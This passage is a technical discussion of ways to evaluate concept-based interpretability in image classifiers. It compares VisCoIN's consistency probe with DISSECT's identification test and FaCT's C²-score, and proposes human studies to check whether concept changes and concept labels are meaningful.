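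DISSECT also has an advantage in this test because its training includes a network that performs the same task and penalises the generator when two concepts make similar edits. The test uses a new classifier, trained afterwards, but the comparison still favours DISSECT as the only method trained for this task. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that studies with people would strengthen their claim that the concepts are meaningful.

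The test would be useful for VisCoIN. A classifier would look at a zero drawing and a high drawing and name which of 256 concepts had changed. Guessing would be right about 0.4% of the time. Pairs of concepts that the classifier often confused would probably be duplicates. An artefact that appears whenever any concept is turned up wouldn't help the classifier tell concepts apart. But a concept that always adds both a squint and a beard would be easy to identify, so accurate identification wouldn't show that each concept makes only one change.

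### Consistency in real photographs

Another approach checks, without a generator, whether a concept responds to similar things in different photographs. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) uses a classifier whose design allows exact calculation of each pixel's contribution to a concept's activation. It combines these contributions with DINOv2, a network that learned general visual features without labels and gives similar features to similar parts of different images.

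For each image I, they average the DINOv2 features over all pixels, weighting each pixel by its contribution to concept k. This gives an embedding E_k(I) of whatever the concept responded to. They then compare the embeddings from different images:

consistency of k = Σ S_I · S_J · cos( E_k(I), E_k(J) )

The sum is over all pairs of different images, and the weights S give more influence to images that activate the concept strongly. The C²-score is the average consistency over all concepts, minus the consistency of a "concept" with random pixel weights.

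The random baseline is 0.0005 when the images come from the whole ImageNet test set, but 0.4008 on average when they come from a single class. Even random regions look fairly similar when all the images show the same kind of object, so without subtracting the baseline, a method that learns separate concepts for each class would have a large unfair advantage.

VisCoIN's consistency test also uses images from a few classes, though the two cases differ because the probe compares two generated versions of the same photograph, which share the object's general appearance. But similar photographs probably have similar latent vectors, and a generator may respond more regularly to the same step when it starts from similar points. Testing a random direction on the same photographs would show how much this similarity raises the probe's accuracy.

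Parchami-Araghi and colleagues report a C²-score of 0.37 for their learned concepts on ImageNet and 0.09 for the individual channels of the underlying network. On the bird data, at the last block of a different network, the concepts score 0.58 and the channels 0.32. These figures aren't comparable with VisCoIN's percentages. A concept that responds to red eyes in every photograph could get a high C²-score, even if turning it up changes something else in the generated image because the generator draws red eyes badly.

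The idea could still be adapted to generated images. Each pixel could instead be weighted by how much it changes between the zero and high drawings, so that the embedding describes only the part of the bird that changed. A small eye would then not be lost in an average over the whole image. The result would depend on how DINOv2 represents similarity, but DINOv2 is at least independent of the classifier that supplied the concepts.

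### Studies with people

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also had 38 volunteers rate their concepts. Each volunteer saw 46 collections of ten images that strongly activated a concept, and rated from 1 to 5 how interpretable and consistent each collection was. They rated the learned concepts well above the network's channels.

Some collections included maps of the pixels that activated the concept. For concepts from an early layer, the average rating was about 0.5 higher with the maps. However, the published comparison covers only concepts that scored 2.5 or less without them. Concepts selected for their low ratings tend to get higher ratings from a second group of people anyway, so the maps may account for only part of the increase.

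The ratings also support the C²-score. For all 38 volunteers, the rank correlation between their ratings of late-layer concepts and the C²-scores was positive. It was above 0.4 for 33 of them and above 0.7 for 20. Each person rated only about 23 late-layer collections, so the individual correlations are imprecise, but it would be very unlikely for all 38 to be positive by chance. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues note that they didn't design the study to test the score, and that a dedicated study could show more.

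No comparable study exists for CC_k, so nobody knows whether people see a more regular change in a concept that scores 95% than in one that scores 75%. Researchers could test this by showing people five pairs of drawings, four made using one concept and one using another, and asking which pair doesn't belong. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. If people do much better with high-scoring concepts than with low-scoring ones, the probe is a reasonable substitute for a human viewer.

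A concept's name needs its own test, because a consistent change can have a misleading label. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used an automatic method to match their concepts with common English words. A concept they describe as "limbs" became "flexible", and one for a person in a sports shirt became "rugby", even though they picked the best of three suggestions for each. Such words may match a concept's activations quite well but leave a reader unsure what to look for.

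An experimenter could test a label in VisCoIN by giving people only the words "red eye" and new pairs of drawings, and asking which drawing in each pair has the concept turned up. Guessing would score 50%, as it does for the probe. A second group should get the same pairs with a label from another concept, since people might pick the right drawing just because it looks exaggerated. If the probe scores 95% but the first group does no better than the second, the concept changes the drawings consistently but has the wrong name.
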